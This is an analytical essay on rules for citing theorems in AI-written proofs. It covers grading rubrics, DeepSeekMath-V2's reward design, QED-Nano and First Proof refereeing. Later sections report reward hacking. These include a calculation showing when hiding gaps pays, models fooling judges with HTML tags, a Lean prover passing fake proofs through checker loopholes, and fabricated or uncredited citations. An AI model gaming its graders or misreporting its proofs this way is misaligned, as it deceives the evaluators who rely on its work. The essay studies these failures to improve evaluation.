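Transferability is an attractive standard for AI-written proofs because it makes the prover's reliability irrelevant. Tanswell and Berg accept that models can write proofs a person could check, but deny that checking can make them proper mathematical justification. Their denial seems too strong, at least for short proofs. The elementary solution of 3ᵐ − 2ⁿ = 1 takes one paragraph, and a reader who follows it has the same reasons to believe the result whether a model or a person wrote it.

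The well-known-theorem rule brings proofs closer to this standard. Easwaran wants papers to rely only on premises that a competent reader already believes, and a famous theorem usually qualifies. A judge can also recognise such a theorem in minutes, without having to trust the prover's account of an obscure source. The rule is stricter than Easwaran, who accepts citations of other papers as long as those papers are transferable too, since a reader could in principle work through them. In practice, that can take a long time. Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, wrote that he would feel very fortunate to get through one fundamental proof, 1,728 pages long, in a year.

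The rule is more lenient than the ideal about famous theorems. A judge who learns of Mihăilescu's theorem from Wikipedia and accepts it is relying on testimony. Easwaran allows this for results outside a mathematician's own speciality, but expects mathematicians to convince themselves of everything at the core of their work. The theorem is the core of the one-line solution of 3ᵐ − 2ⁿ = 1, which leaves the judge little else to consider.

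Easwaran adds that the gaps experts accept in a proof should be valid as well as convincing. The proof about the Φ⁴₃ measure shows why. A judge who doesn't know the field may find it convincing, since each step follows from the one before and the only unsupported claim sounds like common knowledge. An expert such as Hairer rejects it at once. The proof can therefore seem transferable to the judge when it isn't, because transferability is defined by what convinces experts.

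The resemblance to proof as a social process is more superficial. Mathematicians have read, re-proved and applied Bertrand's postulate for more than a century and a half, whereas a new proof that cites it has had one judge, or two for about a tenth of the corpus. De Millo and colleagues would place the new proof at the start of the social process, when a colleague listens at the blackboard. By the standard Andersen and colleagues describe, mathematicians would want several more experts to check the proof before relying on it. The cited theorem's fame does not replace those checks, because the people who checked the theorem did not check this use of it.

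A pass under the rule therefore certifies less than the four premises imply. It means that a judge recognised the outside results the proof openly cites and found no mistake in the rest. The rule does not require the judge to compare the conditions of those results with the proof, so a pass is good evidence that they apply only if the judge did so carefully. Evaluators could ask the prover to state each theorem in full and show that every condition holds. In the Nelson proof, this would have put the theorem's integral next to the one in the question and made the extra matrix easy to see. To catch the false claim in the Hairer proof, judges would also have to treat phrases such as "a fundamental result" as citations, and fail the proof if they could not find a page that states the result for three dimensions.

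## What the rule costs

A fail under the rule can be as misleading as a pass. The judge may be rejecting a sound proof only because it relies on a little-known theorem.

### Correct proofs that fail

The sorting problem that Epoch AI gave Deep Think shows how this can happen. It is a variant of a sample problem from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of 350 problems with short final answers, and it describes a procedure called stack-sorting without naming it. The procedure reads a list of numbers from left to right and puts each one on top of a pile. Before adding a number, it moves every smaller number from the pile to the output, starting at the top. At the end of the list, it moves the rest of the pile to the output, again from the top. The list 2, 3, 1 comes out as 2, 1, 3, which still has one descent, meaning a number followed immediately by a smaller one. The other five orders of 1,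 2 and 3 come out fully sorted.

The problem is about descents. Once a solver has recognised the procedure, they can either recall a formula that Colin Defant published in 2020 or derive it again. A straightforward calculation then gives the answer.

Under the corpus guidelines, a prover that quotes Defant's formula risks a zero, even though the formula is right, because it comes from a research paper and is not a well-known theorem. Deriving the formula with a proof is much harder. For example, the average number of descents that remain is 0, 0, 1/6 and 5/12 for lists of one, two, three and four numbers, and few people would see a general formula in those values, let alone prove one. When Deep Think tried to derive the formula it needed, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and guessing the pattern. That was good enough for FrontierMath, which checks only the final answer. But the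 corpus judges had to fail any proof that generalised from a pattern without proving it, so Deep Think would have failed whether it quoted the formula or derived it this way, despite having the right formula.

But the example also supports checking. Deep Think credited the formula to the wrong paper, and a misremembered formula with the same reference would have looked just as convincing. A fail is defensible for that answer but harder to defend for one that names Defant's paper and quotes it correctly. The prover's version of the rule treats the two alike.

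How many correct proofs the rule rejects depends on how often obscure citations are sound. If four in ten of the proofs that rely on one are correct, the rule rejects four correct proofs for every six bad ones it stops, and if nine in ten are correct, it rejects nine for every one. *QED* found errors in a high share of the citations by strong models in April 2026, which favours the rule. But those errors include wrong attributions and dead links, which can leave the mathematics intact, as they did for Deep Think. As provers get better at citing, more of the proofs the rule rejects will be correct.

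Judges may reject some correct proofs even without such a rule. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems and had the mathematician who wrote each one grade the answers from 0 to 3. When several people graded the same answer, they gave the same mark only 56.2% of the time. If only some graders know an obscure lemma, whether a proof that cites it is accepted may depend on who grades it. The rule at least gives a warning, so the prover can look for another argument.

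### Longer proofs

An AI that is not allowed to cite a result has to prove it. Proving that convergent sequences are bounded takes two sentences, but proving a result from a research paper could take many pages.

Each added step can introduce a mistake. Suppose each step of a proof is sound with probability 0.995, independently of the others. A 20-step proof is then entirely sound with probability 0.90. If the prover needs another 30 steps to prove a lemma it could have cited, that probability drops to 0.78. The extra steps have a 14% chance of containing an error, so proving the lemma is riskier than citing it unless more than 14% of such citations are defective. An error in those steps can invalidate the whole proof even though the lemma is true.

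In return, errors in the added steps are visible on the page. A judge who noticed four out of five of them would miss an error in only about 3% of proofs, whereas nobody can spot a false attribution without opening the source or already knowing it.

The added proof also gives the judge more to read and more to object to. Ma and colleagues found that their AI judge sometimes gave almost no marks to a correct proof because the prover had first written out an approach that failed. The judge could also mark down a geometry proof for leaving a routine equality of angles unstated, so a prover cannot safely keep the added proof brief.

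AI-written proofs are already long for reasons other than the rule. Petrov and colleagues had a strong model shorten correct solutions to contest problems as far as it could without changing the argument. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were 3.5 times longer than necessary. The rule probably didn't cause this excess, because the proof of a needed lemma is part of the argument and should survive the shortening. On contest problems, padding probably adds more reading for judges than the rule does.

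### Fields with few named results

A prover working on a contest inequality can often use a result with its own Wikipedia article, such as the AM–GM inequality or Muirhead's inequality. In a research field, the standard tool may be a numbered lemma in a paper that specialists know well. In the failed proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, the model could cite the Cameron–Martin and Girsanov theorems, which both have articles, on Hairer's probability question, but on Nelson's question it used a theorem from the research literature.

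Unnamed results are common in research. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent preprints and asked OpenAI's models to prove or refute each one, in up to three rounds. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web and had to cite any outside results it used. Preprints made up 29% of its citations, journal articles and other papers 24%, and named results 20%. In the later rounds, stronger models tried the remaining conjectures without web search, and about 60% of their citations were to named results, perhaps because a model that cannot look up papers is more likely to rely on theorems with names. The counts include every kind of reference, such as background on a conjecture's history, so they do not show what share of the answers would break the rule.

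The uneven treatment matters less when evaluators compare models than when they compare fields. If two models attempt the same problems, the shortage of named results hinders both, though it hinders a model more if that model relies heavily on papers. But models might score lower on a benchmark's topology problems than on its inequalities partly because topologists name fewer of their lemmas.

Judges could instead accept what specialists take for granted. A grading prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), written for answers to the *First Proof* questions, tells the judge to accept standard background facts that "an expert referee would grant without citation", but to give cited outside results no benefit of the doubt. This is fairer to fields with few named theorems, since every field has such background facts. However, the judge has to know what an expert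 would accept, and the Wikipedia test is useful because many judges do not.

### Knowledge of the literature

Learning what others have proved is a large part of mathematical research. Scientific American described how the mathematician Ken Ono gave o4-mini an open question in number theory suitable for a PhD student. The model spent the first two minutes finding and mastering the related literature, then tried a simpler version, and had a correct solution in about ten minutes.

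Epoch AI calls background knowledge and creativity "somewhat fungible", because people who know more of the earlier work have less to invent. One contributor to FrontierMath believed a formula his problem needed was nowhere in the literature, until an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Under the well-known-theorem rule, the model would get no credit for finding the formula unless it could also prove it.

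Some evidence suggests that this knowledge affects results. FrontierMath's problem writers rated how much background, precision and creativity each problem demanded. Deep Think did worse on problems that demanded more background (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24), while the link with creativity was much weaker (−0.09). All three correlations are small, and the ratings are subjective. Schmitt and colleagues found that web search raised GPT-5's accuracy on final-answer questions from 51.9% to 60.3% when it had no other tools. They also found that leading models could often identify specialised published results but struggled to find obscure sources such as private lecture notes.

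Access to the literature can also distract a prover. In the first round of their experiment, Jenne and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made a median of 18 web search calls per conjecture, and some of its answers seemed to review the literature more than solve the problem. They turned off web search for the later rounds. The rule may similarly help by removing the reward for finding a paper that settles the question.

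An evaluation need not measure every skill at once, and a score is easier to interpret if it does not mix recall with problem-solving. Leaving out recall matters only if people treat a score obtained under the rule as a measure of research ability.

### From contests to research

The rule restricts solutions to contest problems very little, because setters try to avoid problems that need advanced knowledge. In one problem from the 2024 IMO, for example, a snail must get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column hides more than one. Whenever the snail meets a monster, it starts again from the top, but it remembers what it has seen. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough, which is 3.

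On its first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it meets the monster. If the monster is not at the edge of the grid, the snail can try to pass it on the left and, if that fails, on the right. Each time, it goes down to the third row beside the monster and then across to the cell below the monster. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of these detours can fail. From that cell the snail can go straight down, because it has already found the column's only monster.

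A full solution must also deal with a monster at the edge and show that two attempts are not always enough. Those parts need care and ingenuity but no advanced theorem, so a ban on obscure citations does not make the problem harder.

This defence gets weaker as the mathematics gets more advanced. Jenne and colleagues' models proposed proofs of 55 of the 200 conjectures and counterexamples to another 70, and 84% of these answers passed a check by a fresh copy of the same model. Some of the proofs followed closely from existing results. If a proof combines theorems from two recent papers, a prover under the rule would have to prove both theorems, along with any specialised results their proofs use. In the first round, 93% of answers cited the preprint that contained the conjecture. Read strictly, the rule would stop a prover from using even the lemmas in that preprint without proving them again.

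The rule restricts counterexamples less than proofs. Counterexamples were the answers most likely to cite nothing beyond the source preprint, and some were very simple objects, such as a ring of five points joined by five lines. A judge can often check directly that such an object contradicts the conjecture. If evaluators applied the rule to research problems, models might appear better at refuting conjectures than at proving them, partly because refutations need fewer citations.

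### Measuring the cost

To find out how many correct proofs the rule rejects, evaluators could have judges grade the same proofs with and without it, leaving the other instructions unchanged, and count the verdicts that change. Experts would then need to read the proofs whose verdicts changed and the papers they cite, because a changed verdict counts against the rule only if the proof is correct. Evaluators would also need to know how often verdicts differ when the instructions stay the same. In a study by Dekoninck and colleagues, pairs of judges given the same instructions disagreed on almost 10% of proofs. If the rule changed only 2% of verdicts, this ordinary disagreement could easily hide its effect.

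Nobody appears to have published this comparison. *QED-Nano* (2026) evaluates five grading prompts from earlier work, but the prompts differ in their whole approach to grading, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a citation rule.

*QEDBENCH* had seven AI judges grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs under two marking schemes. One scheme allows whatever an expert would accept as common knowledge, while the other penalises advanced theorems that the prover uses without deriving them. Under the stricter scheme, DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges, failed 16.1% of the proofs that human experts had passed, up from 12.3%. Since the experts had passed 67.7% of all the proofs, DeepSeek-V3 rejected roughly 35 more good proofs under the stricter scheme, while catching roughly 20 more of the proofs that the experts had failed.

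Other judges followed the ban less closely. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and Llama 4 Maverick still passed 72.1% of the proofs that the experts had failed, compared with 74.8% before the ban. These small changes may therefore understate the drawbacks of a properly enforced ban.

The two schemes do not isolate the well-known-theorem rule either, because the stricter one penalises even famous results such as the residue theorem, a standard tool of complex analysis that has a Wikipedia article and that the corpus judges would have accepted. It also demands more detailed derivations. The human experts used only the more permissive scheme, so their marks do not show how many verdicts a ban would change. Even under that scheme, they often deducted between half and three-quarters of the marks when a model used an advanced theorem to skip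 the core of a problem. Some of the proofs that a ban rejects would therefore have lost marks without the ban.

Grading the same proofs twice would also miss proofs that provers lengthened or abandoned because of the rule. To count them, evaluators would have to vary the provers' instructions as well as the judges'.

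## When the rule becomes a training reward

In an evaluation, a citation rule affects only the proofs that the judge grades. Developers can also use an AI judge's marks as a reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The rule can then change how the prover writes every later proof.

Most of the projects described here use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The prover writes several proofs of the same problem, and the judge marks each one. Training makes the prover more likely to write proofs like those that score above the group's average and less likely to write proofs like the rest. Suppose the prover writes four proofs, and the judge gives 1 to two sound ones and 0 to two that cite an obscure lemma. Training then makes the prover less likely to cite the lemma. If all four proofs cite it, they all get 0 and the prover learns nothing from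 that problem. A citation rule therefore affects training only on problems where the prover's attempts get different marks.

### How DeepSeek trained its judge

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a prover and a judge together. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with fatal errors or severe gaps.

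The researchers used these scores to train the judge, which they call a verifier. It lists a proof's faults and predicts the proof's score. If the answer is in the right format, the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted score and the expert's. For a proof that the expert scored 0.5, the verifier receives 1 for predicting 0.5, and 0.5 for predicting either 0 or 1.

The verifier can earn full reward by predicting the right score for the wrong reason, such as flagging a sound step while missing a false lemma. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. It rates each report 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before.

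The meta-verifier does not check for faults that the verifier missed. It is instructed to accept a report that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. It can therefore discourage invented objections to a citation, but only the comparison with the expert's score penalises a verifier for overlooking a bad citation.

### The prover's reward

The prover writes a proof, reviews it and gives it a score. The verifier also scores the proof. The review earns more the closer the prover's score is to the verifier's, and the meta-verifier's rating multiplies this amount. The total reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the review's. If the meta-verifier gives every review full marks, the rewards are as follows:

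| Solution | Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof with a gap, which the prover admits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Proof with a gap, which the prover calls complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed proof, which the prover admits | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed proof, which the prover calls complete | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Shao and colleagues added the review because the prover tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. After training, when the prover had not fully solved a contest problem, it usually identified the real faults in its solution. The models in the Open Proof Corpus rarely reported failure, and the criteria used to grade them gave no credit for doing so.

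### A stricter rule about papers

DeepSeek's prompts for the prover, the verifier and the meta-verifier all contain the clause "referencing anything from any paper does not save the need to prove the reference". A solution that uses a result from a paper can score 1 only if it also contains a completely correct proof of that result. Otherwise it gets 0.5 or 0 under the usual criteria.

This clause applies even to famous theorems. The corpus judges had to accept Mihăilescu's theorem because it has a Wikipedia article. But the one-line solution of 3ᵐ − 2ⁿ = 1 could not get full marks from DeepSeek, because the theorem comes from a research paper and no contest solution will include its proof. It might well get 0, since the omitted proof is nearly the whole solution.

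In another respect the clause is more lenient than the corpus guidelines, under which a solution can receive an immediate zero. A solution that correctly quotes Defant's formula on stack-sorting and proves everything else could earn 0.5. If the other attempts at the problem all score 0, GRPO then trains the prover to favour the solution with the formula, whereas an automatic zero would give that solution the same reward as nonsense.

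The clause is also easier for an AI judge to apply. DeepSeek's verifier works from the problem, the proof and the scoring criteria, so it cannot search Wikipedia. It does not need to check whether a cited paper exists, because the clause requires the submission to include a proof of the cited result either way.

The clause does not mention textbook theorems. A more natural reading than the literal one is that it covers results a solver would know only from research papers, and that the prover may quote standard textbook theorems as usual. Read literally, "any paper" could cover Bertrand's postulate, which Chebyshev proved in an 1852 paper. The short proof that n! is not a square would then have to include a much longer proof of the postulate. Olympiad graders would not ask for that, and DeepSeek's experts probably didn't either.

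The verifier learned to imitate the experts' scores, so its treatment of textbook theorems depends on them. DeepSeek has not released that training data. In the last two rounds of training, a program replaced the experts. It collected several verifier reports on each proof and used the lowest score if enough reports gave it and the meta-verifier confirmed their objections. A few confirmed objections to a borderline result such as Zsigmondy's theorem could outweigh a larger number of reports that accepted it, so this method probably favours a strict reading of the rule.

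The finished model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These were strong results for 2025, though newer models have since done much better. The model used a lot of computation on each problem, starting with 64 proofs, checking each one 64 times, and revising the best for up to 16 rounds.

None of this isolates the effect of the citation clause. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without it, and contest problems seldom need a result from a paper. The results do show that a model trained with such a clause can do excellently in contests.

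### The prompt that QED-Nano did not use

A version of the Wikipedia test was a candidate for another training reward. QED-Nano, released in April 2026, is a small, four-billion-parameter model that writes olympiad proofs. Its developers, who included Dekoninck, compared five grading prompts before training it. Under one, adapted from the corpus, citing a "non-existing or obscure theorem/source" counted as a major mistake if the judge could not immediately find it online. This prompt allowed "widely available theorems" and no longer mentioned Wikipedia.

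This prompt penalised an obscure citation heavily but did not automatically give the proof zero. A proof usually lost one or two marks out of seven for a minor mistake, such as missing an easy special case. For a major mistake, it usually lost "a significant number of points" and could be judged invalid. Calling a step trivial when it is not was also a major mistake.

The developers tested the prompts on 438 solutions that people had already graded. For each solution, they measured how far its mark was above or below the average for its problem, and compared the AI judge's figure with the human one. The two figures differed by an average of 1.57 marks with the corpus prompt and 1.21 with a strict prompt adapted from Ma and colleagues, the smallest difference among the five prompts. The developers used the strict prompt for training. It has no clause about citations, so the rule on obscure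 theorems never entered QED-Nano's reward, though the test does not show that the rule caused the corpus prompt's larger difference.

Instead, the credit for citing a theorem depended on each problem's own marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these schemes for about 5,000 problems. One problem is to count the pairs of grid paths that never meet, where one path runs from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the other runs from (2, 0) to (6, 4), and every step goes up or right. There are 70² = 4,900 pairs. If two paths meet, swapping the parts after their first meeting point gives a path from (0, 0) to (6, 4) and one from (2, 0) to (4, 4). There are 210 × 15 = 3,150 pairs with these new endpoints, and the two paths in each pair always meet, so the answer is 4,900 − 3,150 = 1,750. A solution loses a mark if it states the right formula but neither explains the swap nor names the lemma behind it, so a prover can avoid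 this deduction just by naming the lemma.

Another scheme, for a geometry problem, awards three marks for a step that the prover can complete by citing a named lemma about angles. But it caps a solution at three marks if the prover assumes the result that the lemma helps to prove. Schemes like these can distinguish useful citations from excessive ones for each problem, which a general rule cannot do. But they depend on Gemini having accounted for the theorems that a prover might use.

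DeepSeek's stricter clause may have influenced QED-Nano indirectly. Before using any reward, the developers trained the model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which had learned to write under that clause. Imitation raised its score on one set of olympiad problems from 20.4% to 39.5%, and training with rewards then added only half a point. On a second set, imitation raised the score from 19.5% to 33.3%, and rewards raised it to 44.9%. QED-Nano could have learned to cite theorems the way DeepSeekMath-V2 does, but *QED-Nano* does not report a test of this.

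### A judge trained on the corpus

Dekoninck and colleagues used the well-known-theorem rule to train a judge rather than a prover. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,733 corpus proofs, with both versions of the rule in its prompt, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. On new contest proofs, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised it to 88.1%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On undergraduate proofs, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%.

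The reward depended only on the judge's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". A judge that failed a proof over a harmless citation and missed the real error received the same reward as one that found the error. The judge's accuracy therefore does not show whether it learned to apply the citation rule. DeepSeek built its meta-verifier to address this problem of right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons.

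Training can also make the wording of the rule matter less. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, researchers trained a larger judge on the corpus's human verdicts, once with the corpus prompt and once with the olympiad prompt, which has no citation rule. Of the proofs the judge passed before training, 23% were correct with the corpus prompt and 58% with the olympiad prompt. After training, the figures were 54% and 50%. The human verdicts seem to have influenced the trained judges more than the prompts did.

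The researchers also tested whether the judges had become better at mathematics. They used solutions to problems with numerical answers, and half of the solutions had the right answer. With the corpus prompt, the share of passed solutions that had the right answer rose from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The researchers suspect that training mostly taught the judge to recognise signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications. A prover trained against such a judge could gain marks by adding text that only looks like a justification.

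### What a prover can learn

When a judge does not give full marks for citing a lemma from a research paper, the developers hope that the prover will learn to prove the lemma instead. Provers trained for rigour do write fuller proofs. An experienced evaluator found QED-Nano's proofs more explicit and better structured than those of other small open models, and found that one proof spelled out its algebra perhaps too fully. But QED-Nano's reward had no citation rule, so this is evidence about training for rigour in general.

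The reward can also include a penalty for length, which is an option in Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, a public version of QED-Nano's training set-up. With the penalty on, a prover gains marks for proving a lemma but loses some of them for the extra text.

The prover may instead learn to avoid the lemma. This is useful if the prover finds an elementary proof, but harmful if it abandons a good approach. QED-Nano tends strongly towards long calculations in geometry, where it can write out each step as algebra and needs few named theorems. Its developers think current training methods probably encourage such approaches. Models in the corpus also often used coordinates for geometry, so the tendency is not unique to QED-Nano.

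DeepSeek's criteria can also steer a model away from useful shortcuts without further training. When QED-Nano's developers tried DeepSeek's procedure for revising proofs on contest problems with final answers, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that the procedure rejects solutions with reasonable simplifications and replaces them with ones that look more rigorous but can be less accurate. With another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%. The effect depends on the model, and nobody tested the citation clause separately from the other demands for rigour.

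The most worrying possibility is that the prover learns to drop the reference and assert the lemma as obvious. DeepSeek's formula shows when this would raise the reward. Suppose the verifier gives the proof a score of s, below 1, if it detects the gap. A prover that reports the gap earns 0.76s + 0.24. A prover that leaves the gap unreported and rates the proof as complete earns 1 if the verifier misses the gap, which happens with probability p, and s otherwise. Its average reward is s + p(1 − s), which exceeds the reward for reporting the gap whenever p is greater than 0.24, whatever the value of s.

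Hiding gaps therefore raises the expected reward if the verifier misses more than 24% of them. DeepSeek's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know", which is true only when the verifier notices. Shao and colleagues do not report how often it misses an unsupported lemma. In the study of generative verifiers, GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 seriously flawed proofs, or about 15%. That is below 24%, but nobody had trained the prover to fool GPT-5. Training with rewards favours the kinds of gap the judge misses most often, so it could raise that rate.

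Penalising a prover for calling a step trivial makes this strategy harder, but the prover can also avoid the word "trivial". Half of the failed proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined introduced the unsupported premise without any of the usual warning phrases. Provers do make unsupported claims, but no published experiment appears to show one learning to make them because of a citation rule.

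### Experiments on fooling AI judges

The closest parallel comes from training on other kinds of question. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained marks partly by claiming to be correct. The researchers graded the answers again, instructing the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each mark. Scores fell, mostly because of the new instructions; checking the quoted text lowered them only slightly further. The same approach might stop an unsupported "this is a standard result" from earning marks in a proof, but the experiment did not cover proofs.

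A judge can also reward text that has nothing to do with the argument. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small AI judge to train a model on school mathematics. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's true accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Limiting how far the model could move from its starting point prevented the worst of this. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) also found that AI judges of mathematics are easy to exploit if they have no special training for the task.

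Stronger judges make related mistakes. *QEDBENCH* describes AI judges giving credit to proofs of the wrong statement and to error messages in place of a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro gave a quarter of the marks to one irrelevant proof because it was coherent and well structured, while human experts gave it nothing. A prover could learn to exploit these mistakes, though no prover in that study was trained to do so.

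QED-Nano gives some reassurance. Its developers looked for signs that the model was writing proofs to fool its AI grader and found no clear evidence. An evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's marks on most problems. Gemini gave a much higher mark than the evaluator to only one solution, a long calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps. But the evaluator read only a sample. The training reward also came from a smaller model, not Gemini, so the comparison could have missed tricks that worked only on the smaller model.

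Training can also reward fake formal proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that learned to exploit gaps in the program checking its Lean proofs. The checker let the prover add its own commands and definitions, which it used to make fake proofs pass. The developers wrote a stricter checker and resumed training from an earlier stage. The model then produced fewer fakes and more valid proofs. The developers could repair the reward because a program can detect forbidden commands, whereas no program can reliably detect every unsupported claim in ordinary prose.

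Developers can instead have an AI judge check each informal proof several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight checks pass it. If each check independently missed a gap half the time, all eight would miss it only 0.4% of the time. But if each check independently failed 5% of sound proofs, about 34% of sound proofs would be rejected.

In practice, repeated checks by the same model are not independent. When GPT-5 accepted those seven flawed proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts did not solve the problem, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution. Repeating the check does little to stop a prover that has found a kind of false claim the judge nearly always accepts.

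## Rules that admit the research literature

An evaluation can also let provers cite any public source and have the judge check every citation. First Proof, whose first ten questions drew the invented lemmas about the slice filtration, works this way. For those questions, citations were supposed to give precise statement numbers and point to peer-reviewed articles or arXiv preprints.

Under this rule, the statement number makes a citation quick to check, even if the theorem is not well known. A judge who reads "Lemma 4" can open the paper at Lemma 4 and compare. The limit on sources excludes documents that readers may be unable to find or that the writer can change at any time. It would exclude the note on Martin Hairer's homepage that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited in place of a proof. The rule does not guarantee that the cited result is true, since a preprint may never have been refereed.

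Letting a prover use the research literature creates another problem, because it may find an answer there instead of working it out. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, did not know about.

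First Proof deals with this by choosing its problems carefully. Abouzaid and colleagues used only questions whose answers had never appeared online or in talks. For the next batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues also had the contributors try each candidate problem on several models. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another, at its author's request, because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Choosing problems this way has the same effect as banning Mihăilescu's theorem for one equation, but no prover loses marks for a citation.

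### Grading the second batch

The first batch had no formal grading, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers recruited thirty expert referees and ran the AI systems themselves.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt with instructions to give complete proofs or "careful citations for all intermediate statements". The other three systems, ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton, were harnesses. A harness is a program that calls a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. The four systems submitted 39 solutions to ten problems instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem.

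Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system wrote it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referees would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. Solutions passed if they were rated essentially flawless or needing minor revisions, and a correct, comprehensible solution could not be rated lower than minor revisions "however bad the exposition or citations".

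A bad citation could therefore fail a solution only if the proof depended on it, but under the corpus guidelines a solution could get a zero for using any forbidden result.

ProofCouncil passed six problems, ChatGPT and UCLA's harness passed five each, and Momus, whose run had technical faults, passed one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the individual referees' recommendations. Of the 28 recommendations for minor revisions, 17 were due to citations alone and 11 to a mathematical error or gap.

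Many of the citation faults were failures to give credit. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His problem for First Proof asks for a similar result about bands made of flat triangles, whose edges the map may stretch or shrink. ProofCouncil and UCLA's harness both followed Schwartz's published argument, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing his paper. Both solutions passed because the mathematics was right, but Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism.

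That outcome is reasonable in a test of correctness. The well-known-theorem rule would not have caught the copying either, since it restricts what a prover may cite and does not require the prover to credit anyone.

### Citations at the decisive step

Larry Guth asked for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the same inequality, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the answer from it. The citation gave a statement number and a paper on arXiv, as First Proof's original rule requires. That made it easy to expose, because a reader who turns to Proposition 9.1 finds no such statement, and all three referees caught it.

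A false citation can take referees much longer to resolve when the claim is plausible. In a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, ProofCouncil relied on a claim that it attributed to the literature. It cited one source that proves only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true but unpublished, and that proving it would take substantial work. They then debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it. Checking the two sources would have shown that the step was unsupported, but the referees needed the extra time to find out whether it could be repaired.

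ChatGPT and UCLA's harness made similar errors on a probability problem, each relying on two lemmas that the cited papers do not appear to contain. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of an open conjecture.

These cases fit a pattern that Abouzaid and colleagues found in the referees' reports. The solutions tended to give routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that does not contain the claim. Asking for careful citations had not prevented this.

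But one of the most impressive solutions in the batch needed the research literature. The problem was whether a heat equation with random noise and a sharply concentrated force can have more than one equilibrium distribution. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, using the stochastic sewing lemma from a research paper by Khoa Lê. The human solution also uses a lemma of this kind, but ProofCouncil applied it differently and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless. Under the corpus guidelines, it could have received a zero for quoting Lê's lemma.

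Permission to cite a paper helps only a prover that knows the paper is relevant. In the probability problem, ProofCouncil reached a special case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an unsolved problem almost forty years old, but did not recognise it. A known partial result on that conjecture, which the human solution uses, would have settled the question for every probability up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

The harnesses tried to check their citations, and this seems to have reduced wrong or unsupported citations but not missing ones. ProofCouncil mostly used the same model as the ChatGPT entry, but the referees found wrong or unsupported citations in two of its nine solutions, compared with seven of ChatGPT's ten. They found missing citations in four solutions from each. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that missing citations are harder to catch. A program can check a citation by opening the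 reference and looking for the claim, but it would have to search the literature for uncited earlier work to notice that a citation is missing.

### Separate scores for correctness and credit

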